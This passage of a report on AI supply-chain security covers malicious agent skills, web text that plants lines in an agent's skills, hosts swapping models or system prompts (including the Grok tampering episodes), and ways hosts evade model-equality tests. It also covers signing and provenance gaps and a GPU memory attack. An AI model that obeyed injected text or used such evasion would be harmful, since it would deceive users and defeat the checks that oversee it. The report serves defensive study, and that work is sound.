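A few weeks before AIR's report, the security company Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh, according to The Hacker News. Trail of Bits concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes, while the scanner checks only the version submitted.

Scanning the pages that a skill links to would close part of the gap that AIR used, but a scanner that followed AIR's link during the first review would have found Google's real documentation. The registry would have to rescan linked pages regularly to catch later changes. Even then, a page's owner could show the scanner one version and agents another. The scam sites that Ahmed describes used a similar method, redirecting only selected visitors.

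A registry could avoid this problem by asking authors to put the necessary documentation in the skill's folder, but for a product like Stitch's software kit, that copy would soon be out of date. As a compromise, the skill could keep the link for reference, and the agent's software could ask the user before running any command from a web page. Many users would approve the command without understanding it, but they would at least have a chance to notice an unfamiliar address.

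### Freezing a skill during a session

A stored and scanned skill can still change on the user's disk, because an agent that can edit files can usually edit its own skills. Malicious text on a web page could cause the agent to add a line to a trusted skill, and the line would remain in later sessions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes forbidding such changes while the agent is running.

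Under this proposal, the agent's software checks each skill's signature and permissions at startup, before it reads any outside content, and then freezes the set of skills. If the agent tries to edit a skill, a person has to approve the edit, and the software logs the content hash before and after. An edited skill counts as new and has to pass verification again before the next session. The software also rejects an older signed version of a skill once it has encountered a newer one.

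Metere doesn't treat a signature as proof that a skill behaves well. Skills start as unverified, and while they are, a person must approve every action that the software can't undo, such as sending an email. Once a reviewer has examined a skill, it may perform the kinds of action on its declared list without asking each time. Metere argues that people who have to approve everything soon approve without looking.

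The freeze wouldn't have stopped AIR, because its skill never changed, but the list of permitted actions might have. If the list had allowed the skill to run only one named package installer, the software would have blocked the downloaded script or asked the user about it. If the list had allowed any command, the script would have run. A reviewer would also have had to approve contact with AIR's site, which at least one scanner had already misidentified as the vendor's.

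Metere works for Enclawed, and the proposal draws on software of the same name. The paper outlines a test of the method but does not report how well it blocks real attacks. Freezing also delays repairs, because an agent that runs for weeks keeps a flawed skill until someone restarts it.

Hoppe recommends that people write their own skills, and this would be simpler for the insurer when a skill is as short as its guide to wording refusals. The insurer's staff know how they want to refuse a claim, and a page they write themselves needs no registry or outside link.

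## Hosted models and system prompts changed by their operators

The insurer's staff can write their own guide to wording refusals, but another company hosts the large model that handles difficult claims, so they have no copy of it to hash. Publishers can sign models that people download, but a signature doesn't show which file a remote server has loaded.

The host controls at least five things that shape the answer, and it may change any of them for honest or dishonest reasons.

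| What the host controls | Ordinary maintenance | Saving money | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Installs a newer version | Serves a smaller model | Trains in a backdoor |
| System prompt | Clarifies an instruction | Asks for shorter answers | Adds an order to favour one repair firm |
| Safety filter | Blocks a new kind of abuse | Runs a cheaper filter | Lets an accomplice's requests through |
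| Routing | Avoids a broken data centre | Sends some requests to a smaller model | Sends one customer to an altered model |
| Numerical precision | Moves to new chips | Rounds the weights to fewer bits | Little obvious use |

Hashing the answers doesn't work either. Models usually choose words partly at random, and turning the randomness off doesn't make the answers identical. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of two open models, always taking the most likely next token. The hosts' outputs never matched the local ones exactly. They attribute the mismatch to differences in software and the way graphics processors do arithmetic.

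### Dated and undated model names

Customers choose a hosted model by name. The name gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one release of OpenAI's GPT-5, while the undated name deepseek-chat is a mutable reference to whichever chat model DeepSeek currently offers under that name.

A dated model name protects the customer from ordinary upgrades until the host retires that version. But the customer still has to trust the host to keep the same weights behind the name, as with a version number rather than a content hash. The host may also be able to change the system prompt, the filters or the numerical precision without changing the name.

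A 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of generated programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. Critics pointed out that the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the test tried to run as part of the program. The code itself may have been as good as before, so many readers were wrong to take the drop as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. But a customer's software that ran the answers directly would still have broken after a routine update.

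### The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and people on the social network X can ask it questions in public posts. In May 2025 it began inserting false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. Users reported the false claims.

xAI explained the episode the next day, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI reviewed prompt changes the way it reviewed code, but it said that this review "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change. It didn't name the person responsible or explain how they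 had avoided the review.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and to add checks on employees' ability to edit them. It also promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reported.

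This was the second such change in three months. In February, users who read Grok's system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out.

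The February change was apparently well meant but unapproved. xAI has said too little about the May change for outsiders to judge the motive, and no outside evidence supports its account. Outsiders also couldn't tell how far the May change's effects went. Around the same time, Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

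### Whether publishing a prompt proves which prompt is in use

xAI did publish the prompts. On GitHub, xAI describes the repository as holding the prompts for its chat assistant and for the bot on X. Anyone can read the files, hash them and see when they changed. But the running service doesn't have to load its prompt from that repository. Someone who edited only the live prompt at 3:15 a.m. would have left the published copy untouched.

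Within two months, the published copy of Grok's system prompt proved incomplete. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler", and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI had removed a directive from its prompt. In a later explanation, xAI quoted a line from the system prompt about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, looked for that line in the history of the published prompts and didn't find it. He attributed such gaps to xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use.

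Publishing prompts automatically would prevent accidental omissions, but an intruder with enough access could still bypass it. The repository is useful mainly for criticising prompts that xAI intends to use.

Asking a chatbot about its own model or system prompt is not a reliable check. In May, Grok told users that its prompt instructed it to accept the "white genocide" story as real. This may have been true, but models often give false information about themselves. When Cai and colleagues asked several open models about their size or numerical precision, fewer than 5% of the attempts succeeded. A host can also put a false identity in the system prompt, and most models will then repeat it.

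### A statistical test for a changed model

A customer can instead compare many answers from the same service at two different times. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this that needs only the text of the answers. The insurer would send the host 25 prompts about ten times each and store the 250 answers as a baseline. Later it would send the same prompts with the same settings, and compare answers to the same prompt two at a time, counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is:

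average matches between two old answers + average matches between two new answers − 2 × average matches between an old and a new answer

If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, so the result is close to zero. Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new ones at 14, and an old and a new one at 10. The result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. To judge whether 6 is large, the insurer randomly splits all 500 answers into two piles, recalculates the result, and repeats this 1,000 times. If no more than 5% of the splits produce 6 or higher, the insurer concludes that the service has changed.

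Gao and colleagues tried the test on open models they had altered. With ten answers per prompt, it detected rounded or watermarked models (watermarks are hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It always detected a swap to a different model, except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected 75% or 76% of swaps between similar versions. It usually missed a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, but few customers would object to that change because 16-bit weights are a widely accepted standard.

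In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 Llama services run by nine companies against Meta's published weights. They flagged 11 as differing from those weights, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed techniques that could alter the answers. One of the two was Together AI, whose services all passed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, and the paper declares this interest.

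The test can't show why a service's answers differ from the original model's. The answers from Perplexity's copy of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's original as much as the original's differ from GPT-3.5 Turbo's. But Perplexity's answers also varied less from one request to the next, which a different randomness setting might explain without any change of model.

If a model's weights are secret, the insurer has no independent copy of the original to compare the hosted service with. It can use a baseline from January to detect that the service changed in March, but not to confirm that the host was serving the advertised model in January.

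### Testing every week for a year

If the insurer runs this test every Monday at the 5% level, a service that never changes will still trigger an alarm in about one week out of 20. The insurer can set a stricter level, or respond to each alarm by collecting another 250 answers and acting only if a second test also detects a change.

| Rule | False alarms expected in a year | Chance of at least one |
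|---|---|---|
| One test at the 5% level | 2.6 | 93% |
| One test at the 1% level | 0.5 | 41% |
| A test at the 5% level, then a second to confirm | 0.1 | 12% |

The second test makes real changes harder to catch. If each test detects a particular change 77.4% of the time, both detect it 60% of the time. But a lasting change would still be present the following Monday, so the insurer would have a 94% chance of confirming it within three weeks. A change that lasted less than a day, as Grok's apparently did in May, would probably begin and end between two Mondays.

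These figures treat the tests as independent. But each week's test uses the same baseline, so an unrepresentative baseline could cause false alarms several weeks in a row. A larger baseline reduces that risk, and the confirming test should use a separate baseline.

A confirmed alarm gives the insurer a reason to ask the host what changed and to rerun its own checks on claim letters. If the insurer calls the model by an undated name, the host may have switched that name to a new version. In that case, the insurer would collect a new baseline but should keep the old one to catch gradual drift.

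### Changes that escape the tests

Cai and colleagues studied hosts that try to avoid detection and found that a host could defeat Gao and colleagues' test by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. When a fifth of the answers came from a rounded version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the test did no better than chance. With smaller models, it detected rounding less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the rounded version. That is much worse than Gao and colleagues' median, although the two groups used similar prompts and the same similarity measure. A customer should therefore measure the detection rate on its own prompts before relying on either figure.

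Other methods that use only the text also failed to detect rounding. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish rounded models from the originals, which were right about half the time. Exam scores barely differed, with one Llama model scoring 78.17% on a general-knowledge test and its rounded version 77.84%. This is partly reassuring for the customer, since a substitute that gives nearly the same answers does less harm, but the customer may still be paying for something it didn't get.

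A host can also recognise the test. If it sees the same 25 prompts every Monday, it can send those to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. The insurer could make this harder by using past claim letters as prompts and mixing them into the week's traffic.

The tests are probably better at detecting changes made to save money than malicious ones. A smaller or rounded model handles every request, so any prompt may reveal it. A malicious host or an intruder could add a sentence to the system prompt that takes effect only when a letter mentions a certain garage, and 25 letters about other garages might not reveal it. Changing the weights is riskier for the attacker. When Gao and colleagues trained a model further on programming examples, their test detected the difference more than half the time on prompts unrelated to programming.

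### Resellers that serve a different model

Some customers buy access through a reseller, which passes requests on to the company that runs the model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which often serve countries where the companies that run the models don't sell access. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They then tested eight models at each of three resellers by comparing the answers to selected questions with those of known models.

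Of the 24 services, 11 failed to match the advertised model. In a trial on services the researchers set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest services on average. But the trial covered only three models and three kinds of substitution.

The evidence is most convincing when a service both matches a different model and performs like it. Two resellers' services, sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner, which works through a problem before answering, behaved like DeepSeek's cheaper chat model. At one, accuracy on competition mathematics was 38.89 percentage points below the official service's. Another service, sold as GPT-4o-mini for 9% more than OpenAI's price, resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

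Other failures are harder to interpret. Two services sold as GPT-5 matched an open model with 9 billion parameters, yet they scored within eight points of the real GPT-5 in mathematics. A model that small is very unlikely to score so high, so the substitute may have been misidentified, or the resellers may have mixed several models. One service sold as DeepSeek's undated chat model matched a dated DeepSeek release from March 2025, possibly because nobody had updated it. Two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer 2.5 Flash, which may have been an upgrade, though one reseller charged about seven times Google's price for it.

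Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly at each, compared with 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers limited how long the model could reason, to save money. Since 11 of the 17 services run on the same family of open-source software, a shared fault might also explain why the three scores were so close. When the detected model differs from the advertised one, the researchers call it a "deceptive model claim", but they stress that a mismatch doesn't prove intent.

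All of these measurements date from September to December 2025. They show that resellers served something else during that period, but not whether any had started honestly and switched later.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper test, in which a model chooses from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them. The researchers first collect 5,000 answers from a trusted source, usually the official service. Each later audit takes 250 requests, 50 for each of five questions, and costs between $0.003 and $0.048, so it is easy to repeat. For the four models studied in most detail, the audit gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time when the reseller either served the advertised model or replaced it completely.

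The audit also raises alarms when the model is the right one but its instructions have changed. With DeepSeek's model, adding a request for direct answers or a particular format made the audit fail at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive, and passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes such as adding a neutral system prompt. These alarms may be useful to a customer who wants to know about new system prompts, but they don't prove that a reseller has swapped the model.

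### Proof from the hardware

Secure hardware can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a distant customer can check it, a process called remote attestation:

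1. When the host starts the service, the hardware measures the software it loads.
2. The hardware signs this measurement with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.
4. If both are right, the customer sends its data.

The graphics processor provides its own report, but this shows only that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA processor running in its protected mode (*EnclaveX*, 2026). To learn which model is running, the customer also needs a measurement that covers the weights, such as a measurement of a program that checks their hash before loading them. Cai and colleagues add that somebody has to publish the expected hashes, and that the software around the model should be open source so that outsiders can work out what a measurement means.

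A company that keeps its weights secret could still usefully share a hash of the model with the insurer. The insurer wouldn't know what the hash stood for, but it could check whether Friday's hash matched Monday's. The hash would also change after every legitimate update, and the insurer would have to decide each time whether to test the model again.

Speed is no longer a serious obstacle to running models on protected hardware. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts the slowdown on one generation of NVIDIA chips below 7% for most requests. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of under 3% in total output when a server handled 64 requests at once, though users waited about 16% longer for the first word. According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are building services on protected hardware. Purely mathematical proofs that a host ran the right model are much slower. Gao and colleagues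 cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one answer from a small image-recognition model.

The measurement covers what the host loaded at launch. If the measured program fetches its system prompt from a database for each conversation, someone could edit the prompt there without changing the attestation. To make such edits detectable, the host would have to include the prompt in the measured software or have the program report the prompt's hash with each answer. Similarly, a reseller can attest to its own forwarding program but not to the machine on which another company runs the model.

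Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from protected hardware by observing side effects such as timing, and an attacker who obtained a signing key that way could forge a measurement. But *From Models to Services* stresses that customers can't turn the protection on or check it unless the host agrees, which is the main limit for most of them. A host that secretly runs a cheaper model to save money has little reason to agree.

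## Signing and provenance for models, and what they leave out

A company that hosts a model can refuse to prove which weights it runs. A publisher that lets people download its model, however, can sign the files so that anyone can check a copy against the signature, wherever the copy came from. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a common format for such signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

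### From a folder of files to one signature

Suppose claims-lab, the invented publisher of letters-de, wants to sign its model, which consists of a configuration file, a tokenizer and the weights. It could sign each file separately, but users would then have to fetch and check several signatures, and files from different releases could end up together. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, therefore recommends one signature for the whole set:

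1. A signing program computes a content hash of every file. To save time, it can hash several files at once or split a very large file into parts.
2. The program writes a manifest, a list that gives each file's path and hash in a fixed layout.
3. claims-lab signs the manifest, either with a private key or with a short-lived certificate.
4. The program saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were. If claims-lab uses the signing service Sigstore, the program also records the signature in a public log.
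5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results.

claims-lab would have to guard a private key for years, and a thief who copied it could sign anything. Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. The publisher's build system proves its identity to a login provider, such as GitHub or Google, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still check the signature years later.

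Sigstore also argues that the log keeps a rogue insider from releasing models under the company's name. The log makes such a release visible, but someone at the company has to monitor the log to notice it.

OpenSSF's signing tool uses the same hashing scheme and file format for either kind of key. The signature file stores the manifest as a statement in the format of in-toto, a project for signed claims about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature, and an outer bundle adds the certificate or public key needed to check them. *Sentry* (2025) also uses this structure for datasets.

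### One altered file out of three

The insurer downloads letters-de from a mirror site and checks it. The table shortens the hashes to four invented characters.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the insurer's disk | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 3b70 | 3b70 | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | c19d | 84e2 | No |
| model.safetensors | f605 | f605 | Yes |

Someone changed the tokenizer after claims-lab signed the model. The insurer's software should reject the whole model, even though the weights are intact.

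The attacker could try to hide the change by writing 84e2 into the manifest, but then claims-lab's signature would no longer match it. The attacker could also sign a new manifest with their own identity. That signature would be mathematically valid, so the insurer's software has to check who signed as well as whether the signature matches. For Sigstore signatures, the OMS tool requires the user to supply the expected identity and the login provider that verifies it.

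An attacker could also leave all three files alone and add a fourth, such as a Python script. CoSAI suggests that model hubs could reject files not listed in the manifest, and the insurer's software should do the same.

If claims-lab had signed only the weights, the altered tokenizer would have passed verification. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other small files that publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack. The paper adds that publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they treat templates as text they may want to edit later.

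### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the insurer knows that the holder of a particular key or identity signed a manifest of file hashes, and that the files on its disk matched those hashes when it ran the check. With Sigstore, it also knows roughly when the manifest was signed.

Verifying the signature doesn't show whether the model is safe, how claims-lab trained it, or whether a newer version exists. CoSAI accepts that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But it also claims that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". That can't be right, because if a signed model turns out to be harmful, the signature is evidence of who released it.

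CoSAI also says that signing completely removes the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. This is true for users who check the signature and know who should have signed the model. Even then, the hub can serve them an older version that the publisher also signed.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge. One example is a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA released those files, but checking whether they match Meta's originals would require a signature or hashes from Meta. HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting the format too.

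Hugging Face supports signatures on commits rather than on model files. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%). *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that only 20.2% of the signatures on Hugging Face were sound, compared with 68.5% on Maven, a registry for Java packages, and 100% on Docker Hub, which distributes container images. A signature can fail if, for example, the key has expired or nobody can find the public key.

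Those figures predate OMS, and nobody seems to have published a count of signed model files since. The share is probably still small, because the largest hub doesn't require signing.

Signing is uncommon among software developers. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 38,586 of 399,520 commits (9.65%), after excluding bots and edits made on GitHub's website, which GitHub signs automatically. In machine-learning projects, 82 of 1,723 contributors (4.75%) had correctly signed at least one commit. The first percentage is of commits and the second is of contributors, so neither can be compared directly with the 0.21% of repositories on Hugging Face.

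A signed commit also gives a weaker assurance than a signed set of files. If one employee signs a commit that adds the weights, and another later changes the tokenizer in an unsigned commit, a user who downloads the newest version gets both the signed weights and the changed tokenizer. Schorlemmer and colleagues say that a commit signature gives assurance only about the changes in that commit. The signature technically covers a hash of the whole folder, but the signer may have looked only at their own change. An OMS signature is also easier to use outside Git, because the publisher can distribute it with the files to any mirror.

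### Records of how a model was made

CoSAI distinguishes a claim about a model's bytes from a claim about its origin, which takes the form "process P made model X from inputs I, as identity A attests". For letters-de, claims-lab could write an in-toto attestation that identifies the model by hash and lists the base model, the training data and the commit of the training script. If each input also has a hash, an investigator who later discovers a poisoned dataset can search for every model trained on it.

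The value of a provenance record depends on who writes it and how easily they could falsify it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines, grades software builds on both. The last column applies its build levels to a model.

| Build level | Requirement | For letters-de |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | claims-lab states which script and inputs it used |
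| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | The training service signs, so an engineer can't simply write a false record |
| 3 | The service isolates each build and keeps its signing key out of the build's reach | Even a malicious training script can't forge the record |

Version 1.2 of SLSA added a separate track for how a project protects its source code. Users can set rules based on the levels, such as refusing any release without a level 3 record. A rule requiring an attestation would have caught Cline 2.3.0, which had none.

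Models are further behind. OMS signs files, and CoSAI describes signed provenance as an aim for later releases. File signing is the first of three levels on CoSAI's scale. The second links each model's signature to those of the models it came from, and the third adds detailed records that software can check against a company's rules.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a product's components, including the name, version and supplier of each. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, are both formal standards.

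*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated AI bills of materials from Hugging Face repositories and scored them out of 100, with a mean of 54.31. The required fields were always present because they are basic facts that the hub already holds. Fields drawn from model cards, where publishers describe their models, were on average only 19.51% complete. The study looked at models that other people reuse, so abandoned experiments don't explain the gaps.

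Provenance records are weakest for training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 136,890 of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models (7.1%) declared any training dataset in their metadata, while 29.6% declared a base model. Every trained model has training data to declare, even if it has no base model. However, fewer than 8% of the models had any likes, so many are probably experiments that their makers saw no reason to document.

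In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX list a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. A publisher can sign the finished list, which would show who wrote it and that nobody had changed it since. But a publisher who forgot or chose not to list a dataset could still sign the incomplete list.

Most official guidance on bills of materials is voluntary. In August 2025 the US agency CISA issued a draft update of its minimum contents for software bills of materials that would add a hash for each component. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have set out a shared approach for AI, which also has no legal force.

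European Union law requires less than a full provenance record. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to draw up a software bill of materials covering at least the direct dependencies, though they don't have to publish it. The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary can disclose that a model was trained on web pages without identifying the pages or their versions. Neither law specifies a signature on the model's files.

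### Old versions with valid signatures

An attacker can replay an old signed model just as they can replay an old signed tool definition. If claims-lab releases version 4 of letters-de to fix a dangerous flaw, an attacker who controls a mirror can keep offering version 3, whose signature is still valid.

The Update Framework (TUF), which began as university research in 2009, protects software updates against this replay attack. A project using TUF signs several small files besides the software. One lists the current software files and their hashes. Another records which versions of the lists belong together, so an attacker can't combine old and new ones. A third points to the newest record and expires quickly, perhaps after a day.

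In TUF, a client that has seen version 4 of a file rejects version 3. A new client has no earlier version to compare against, but it rejects the attacker's short-lived file once that file has expired, and the attacker can't renew it without the right key. For the most important files, TUF can require signatures from several people, such as three out of five, so one stolen key isn't enough to forge them.

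Docker built a signing service on TUF, but no major model hub is known to offer an equivalent for models. The OMS format holds file hashes, a signature and optional notes, so a user can't tell from it whether a newer version exists. A program that requests the main branch on Hugging Face relies on the hub's servers to identify the newest commit.

TUF steers users towards the newest version, which was the harmful one in attacks like that on LiteLLM. A team that pins a model to a specific hash doesn't need protection against replay, but it does need a way to learn that the publisher has withdrawn that version.

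Methods for withdrawing a model's signature are poorly developed. A publisher who signs with a long-lived key can revoke the key if it is stolen, but this also casts doubt on every legitimate model signed with it. With Sigstore, the certificate expires almost immediately, so there is little to revoke, yet the signature remains valid indefinitely, even if the publisher later regrets releasing the model.

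A company can fill this gap with a list of forbidden hashes that its software checks before loading any model. To help compile the list, investigators can search Sigstore's log for everything signed with a stolen identity.

### Unsigned models and unchecked signatures

Schorlemmer and colleagues compared registries to find out what persuades publishers to sign. Maven requires signatures, and nearly all of its packages had them. On PyPI, signing declined after the registry stopped encouraging it. High-profile attacks and new industry standards made no measurable difference to signing rates. Maintainers who had signed once usually kept signing, which suggests that the main obstacle is getting started.

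Hugging Face could therefore probably do more by changing its upload process than anyone could by publicising attacks. Sigstore proposes that hubs check signatures at upload and sign any model that arrives without one. A hub's own signature would show that the files hadn't changed since they reached the hub, but not that they came from the named publisher. It also wouldn't protect users from the hub itself.

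Signatures also don't protect users who never check them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual task, even for NVIDIA's signed catalogue. NVIDIA's instructions have the user install a tool, download the model and its signature, fetch NVIDIA's certificate and run a command. The model works even if an engineer downloads it and skips the verification.

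The paper proposes putting the check in the program that fetches the model for the server. Engineers set the rule once, and the server never receives a model that fails it. CoSAI recommends checking after the download and again immediately before the software loads the model from disk.

The first check has a weakness because NVIDIA tells users to fetch the certificate from an address belonging to the same catalogue as the model. An attacker who controlled that catalogue could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A user who had kept the certificate from an earlier visit, or got it from elsewhere, would notice. Users also download the checking tool, and NVIDIA advises them to verify its hash when they install it.

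### Signatures on harmful models

A malicious publisher, such as the one behind postmark-mcp, can also sign a harmful version. CoSAI responds that users can stop trusting a publisher who has made a false claim. This limits later harm but doesn't protect the first victims.

A better answer is to collect signatures from more than one party. CoSAI allows others to attach their own claims to a model, so a reviewer could test letters-de and sign a statement that names its hash. If claims-lab then released an altered version, it would carry the publisher's signature but not the reviewer's. The insurer could load only models that carried both. This would tie approval to the exact files the reviewer had tested, but it would delay every legitimate update until the reviewer had tested and signed it.

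The reviewer's signature is still only as good as the review, which can miss a hidden trigger.

### Conversion, rounding and further training

Many people run a model that its publisher never signed. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. A volunteer can round the weights to 4 bits (quantization), which shrinks the file to about 3.5 GB. The new file has a different hash from the original, so users can't verify it with the publisher's signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap".

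CoSAI recommends that whoever changes a model should sign the result and link it to the original. The volunteer would state that a particular version of a particular program turned the file with hash f605 into the file with hash 20ab. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, users can test this statement by verifying the original, running the conversion themselves and comparing hashes. This takes some computing time, but users don't have to trust the volunteer.

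Fine-tuning is harder to check because two training runs on the same data usually end with different weights. With ordinary software, if the developers have made the build reproducible, two people can compile the same source code separately and compare the results byte for byte. Training results vary because the software draws random numbers and graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time. The order matters because computers round after every addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences can grow over billions of operations.

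Developers can force a fixed order and fixed random numbers, which slows training somewhat, but few outsiders could afford to repeat a large training run. The best available substitute is a record from a training service that the publisher doesn't control, as at SLSA's third build level. Outsiders can then trust the service instead of repeating the work. If a publisher trains models in its own data centre, it controls the service, so outsiders would again have to trust the publisher.

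### Inputs with no fixed bytes

A provenance record that lists LAION-400M as the training data doesn't show which pictures the publisher received, since the pictures behind the links change. Sharif points out that Sigstore's model signatures don't cover training data. Sigstore's developers hope to extend signing to datasets, and a publisher can already hash the files it trained on and include the hash in an attestation. This would stop the publisher from later changing its account of what it had used, though it wouldn't make the data public.

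Hosted models can't have a lasting file signature because users never hold the files, and linked web pages can't have one because their text is meant to change. Some partial substitutes exist. Remote attestation can cover a hosted model if the host cooperates, a registry can sign a stored copy of a linked page, and ETDI proposes signatures on tool definitions.

### An identity that someone else can take over

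All these methods assume that an identity keeps referring to the same person or organisation. A flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing made that assumption false until GitHub, which owns npm, fixed it on 2 October 2026.

Trusted Publishing replaces long-lived tokens, like those stolen from LiteLLM and Cline, with a short-lived proof of identity. A package's owner tells npm which GitHub repository may publish it. When that repository releases a new version, GitHub issues the proof of the repository's identity, and npm accepts the release.

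npm, however, recognised the repository by name instead of by its permanent ID number. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that the security company Bloom found more than 1,500 packages open to attack for this reason. Suppose a developer publishes a package from old-name/claims-tools and later gives up the account. If a stranger could register old-name and create a repository called claims-tools, GitHub would correctly confirm the repository's name and npm would take the stranger for the developer. The stranger's release could even carry a genuine provenance record, because it really would have come from old-name/claims-tools.

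The packages had more than 10 million downloads in total, or about 6,700 each on average, so most were probably minor. These are Bloom's own figures, in a contributed article. Bloom also says it stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of the affected packages, but doesn't suggest that anyone had tampered with it. By Bloom's count, agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, far more than most users would check by hand.

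Checking the permanent ID solves this problem, but doesn't help if someone steals the original account, because the ID stays the same. The fix also came almost four months after Bloom's report.

Model signatures could fail in the same way. A company that accepts any model signed by a certain repository should record the repository's ID as well as its name, because the name can change hands. Email addresses can also change hands. Someone who buys an expired domain can recreate its addresses and may then be able to obtain certificates for them.

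### Between the check and the answer

Even a perfect check covers the files only at the moment it runs. A careful program avoids the time-of-check to time-of-use problem on disk by reading the file once, then checking and loading that same copy. After that, the weights are in graphics processor memory, where no file signature protects them.

*GPUHammer* demonstrated an attack on a model in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation processor with 48 GB of GDDR6. It assumed that the attacker and the victim took turns on the processor, as customers of some cloud services do. The attacker first searched its own memory for bits that flipped when it read nearby rows rapidly. It then released that memory, waited for the victim's model to occupy it, and read the nearby rows again.

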